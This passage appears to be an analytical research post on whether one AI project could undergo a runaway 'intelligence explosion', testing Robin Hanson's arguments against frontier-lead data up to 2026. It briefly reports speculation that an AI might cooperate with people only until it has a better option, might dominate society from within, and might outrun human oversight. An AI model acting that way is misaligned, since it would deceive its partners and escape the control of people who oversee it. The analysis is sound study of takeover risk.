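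A calculation shows why step 5 matters. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of everyone else's combined capability and doubles its own every three months. To catch up, it needs about ten more doublings than they do. If everyone else stands still, this takes two and a half years. If the same advances let everyone else double every six months, it takes five years, and if they also double every three months, the project never catches up.

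Hanson argues that a project that kept its advances to itself would earn nothing from selling them, and that it needs revenue to grow.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of the argument. Hanson says there that believers in a local explosion must assume that a very powerful set of architectural innovations exists, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. He gives fifteen reasons for doubt in a single paragraph. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites are often weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. One of the fifteen reasons, that new AI architectures were becoming rarer, looks weaker in hindsight, because in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

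### Intel and the gains from trade

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that self-improving superhuman systems already exist. His example is Intel, which designs each generation of its chips with large teams of people and computers. Faster chips allow better simulations and let design software do more of the work, so each generation helps Intel design the next. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, as did Google's. Vinding adds that such companies are still a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it completely. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, he expects chip production and energy would soon limit their progress.

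Intel is good evidence that a feedback loop need not run away. It is weaker evidence about AI, because faster chips didn't make Intel's engineers smarter, and every cycle still needed people. Intel also illustrates step 5 of Hanson's argument, because it sold its chips to anyone who wanted them, so faster computers sped up everyone else's design work as well as its own.

Sotala reports Hall's argument that an AI would do better to trade than to work alone. The rest of the economy improves while the AI improves itself, so the AI should concentrate on what it does best and buy the rest. Suppose it can write a software tool in 1 hour or design a chip in 10, and outside firms need 20 hours for either. The AI is better at both, but it would need 50 hours to design five chips itself. If it trades two tools for each chip, it gets the five chips for 10 hours of work. The outside firms also gain,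 because they spend 100 hours on chips and receive tools that would have taken them 200.

The example also shows a limit of Hall's argument. An AI trying to get richer should trade, but one trying to overtake its trading partners also has to consider how much they gain. Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, expects an AI to cooperate only until it has prepared a better alternative. He adds that an AI might dominate human society from within, for example by becoming a political leader, and would then not need to out-innovate anyone.

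People may not be part of this trade for long. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience an hour's wait for a person as about six weeks, so it would rather hire another fast mind for any purely mental job. In Hall's scenario, the community of AIs grows to the equivalent of five billion people within a decade and comes to trade mostly with itself. Hall thought people could not oversee such a community in real time, because a change in its ideas could spread around the world in minutes. He agreed with Hanson that no single AI is likely to get far ahead of the rest, but he expected AIs as a group to leave people behind. Their need for physical goods would slow them down, because they would have to wait for factories as people do.

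### An improvement that helps with every task

The most direct reply to Hanson disputes his third step. If one learning method produces all the modules, a project that improves the method improves thousands of modules at once. DeepMind showed something like this within board games when it used almost the same method for Go, chess and shogi, and language models have shown it across many subjects.

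One commenter asked Hanson how many copies of von Neumann would match the rest of the world's work on AI, and guessed fewer than ten, perhaps only one. Limiting the comparison to AI work is useful, because a project that outpaced the AI industry would not yet have to outpace other industries, such as oil. But the guess assumes that each copy controls a whole laboratory's money and staff. It also assumes that one team has a von Neumann while its rivals have only ordinary geniuses, and Hanson disputes whether such a gap could open.

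Another commenter replied that the fastest changes come from new ideas about how to use what already exists. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by having doctors disinfect their hands, and Malcom McLean transformed freight transport with the shipping container. Neither needed thousands of better parts. Both examples show that a single idea can bring large gains, but anyone who saw the idea could copy it. Other hospitals were slow to follow Semmelweis because they did not believe him. Such an idea gives one project a lasting lead only if rivals ignore it or never learn of it.

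Since 2014, it has become easier for a company to make money from an advance while keeping it secret. The company can sell a model's answers without revealing the model's parameters or how it trained them. But it can't hide everything, because rivals can train their own models on the answers, and staff who change employers take ideas with them.

### One large cost and many small ones

A general system might be very expensive to build but cheap to adapt to each new task. Suppose that automating any single task separately costs $1 trillion. A company would start with the most profitable task and slowly work through the others. Now suppose that a general system costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task still costs $1 trillion to automate, but each one after that costs a thousandth as much.

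The table compares total costs in trillions of dollars. The last column gives the totals if adaptation costs $100 billion per task, perhaps because each task requires slow experiments or unwritten know-how.

| Tasks automated | Each task separately | General system, $1 billion per task | General system, $100 billion per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
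| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 101 |

If adapting a general system to each task is cheap, a company that has spent $998 billion can automate nothing, while one that has spent $2 trillion can automate a thousand tasks. This is a single large jump, whereas Hanson expects many small steps. If adaptation costs $100 billion per task, the general system is still well worth its price, but companies again automate tasks one at a time.

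Real models have become more general in steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, so companies could sell something long before they had finished. The cost structure also favours a handful of firms over a single one. Few companies can pay the large initial cost, but any that can may build its own system, and nothing in the example would stop a second company from doing so a few months later.

### How long leads have lasted

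Yudkowsky uses "foom" to mean something extreme. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his description of a machine that could quickly deliver advances that would take people decades. Nothing like that has happened, but the public record shows how quickly rivals catch up at today's pace.

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI says no model since has led for as long. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Up to June 2026, the median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

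Those seven weeks are for individual models, and companies have kept the lead for longer. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the top model from August 2025 to the middle of June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. In that period, OpenAI's leading models were mostly overtaken by newer OpenAI models.

The margins were small. The largest step from one leader to the next in those months was 3.4 points, when GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro. In June GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and each score was uncertain by several points, so some changes of leader may not be real. In a slightly different edition of the index, Google led for two weeks in February and March 2026 with a model that never leads in the other edition.

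Another measure of how fast advances spread is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) analysed another index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

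Other comparisons give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and about seven in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.
- Tests with private questions, which developers cannot train for, suggest that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half.

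A new kind of model can also spread quickly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* says an open model took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level, but that DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

All this counts against the idea that one company is already pulling away, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if progress became much faster. If capability doubles once a year, a project with a four-month lead is about 1.3 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times. This is why Bostrom thought only the first project would matter, even if others were close behind. His conclusion depends on the gap staying at four months while everything else speeds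 up. The gap might shrink if followers use AI to copy the leader faster, or grow if the leader stops releasing anything to copy.

### Hidden models and concentrated computing power

A public index can rank only models that outsiders have tested, and companies use others privately. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, an internal model produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *AI #188*, Zvi reports that OpenAI pulled a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not behave as intended, and that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon before outside users could try it.

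So a company may be further ahead than the index suggests. But its rivals also have unreleased models, and nobody outside can compare them. A model that a company holds back earns nothing from customers, as Hanson said, though it can still help the company's own researchers.

Some evidence suggests that this internal help has become large. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report's guess that AI caused around 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The report measures progress on Anthropic's internal index and uses data that outsiders cannot see. The same article summarises Naam's more recent counterarguments that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each further gain will require exponentially more computing power and money.

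If the METR estimate is right, Anthropic has a feedback loop, but it probably isn't the only company with one. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that all the major American laboratories have begun to automate large parts of their research, and predicts that each will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. A loop that runs in several companies at once fits Hanson's fifth step better than it fits a local explosion.

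Computing power is a stronger reason to take a single runaway project seriously, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But in the past, more computing power has not been enough to lead. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, yet Grok 4 scored lower. In April 2026, DeepSeek almost matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the computation, though eight months after GPT-5 came out.

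Computing power could matter more once AI systems do the research. A company with ten times as many computers as its nearest rival could then run ten times as many AI researchers, as well as more experiments. Today a rival can partly make up for having fewer computers by hiring good people, but automation would remove that option.

### What foundation models have changed

Hanson claimed that a project would have to improve thousands of modules separately. Foundation models, large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, have weakened this claim because a better training method can improve many skills together. The claim remains stronger for skills that depend on slow experiments or unwritten know-how.

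In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson conceded that recent systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture", though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. He also noted that the best system was not much better than the second and third best, which has broadly remained true since. His observation that these systems did basically no self-improvement is out of date now that models write most of the code at some AI companies.

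His picture of a small team with few resources no longer fits either. The companies most likely to automate AI research are among the best funded in the world, so they would have less catching up to do than the project he imagined. Hall had expected something like this. Commenting on Muehlhauser's post, he compared AI to aviation, which attracted little money until the Wright brothers' demonstrations convinced people that aeroplanes worked. Investment then led to better aircraft, which attracted more investment, and the resulting growth was very fast but spread across a whole industry.

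In 2023 Hanson listed three requirements for a local explosion, each of which he considers rare: a very large single advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two probably go together, since a machine able to improve itself would provide both, which would raise the odds to about one in a hundred. Foundation models improve abilities broadly, but so far they have advanced in fairly small steps, most of which rivals have matched within months.

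Hanson's most recent statement, *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, treats the nature of intelligence as the main point of disagreement. He writes that the best mathematics students tend to learn other hard jobs well, but that a country that trained everyone in mathematics would not get rich by selling mathematics. He bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a special set of general tricks. On this view, an AI that improved explosively at mathematics and coding would not learn most other jobs much faster, and would take decades to spread through the economy.

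As evidence, he points out that the total pay of programmers has not noticeably risen, though economists would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. One commenter answered that most companies have not made a yearly hiring plan since coding agents became useful. Another thought organisations caused the delay, because colleagues have to understand and trust a change before they accept it. If so, AI could become far more capable than its effect on the economy suggests, and a company that let its AI systems work without this kind of review might move much faster than others.

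Hanson accepts one exception, that a single AI could upset the balance of power if it became far better than all others at the military and security side of coding, though much less so if many companies sold similar abilities. Such a project would not have to learn medicine or run oil rigs first. Open models also trail the leaders by more in cyber capability, at six to seven months compared with four on the general index.
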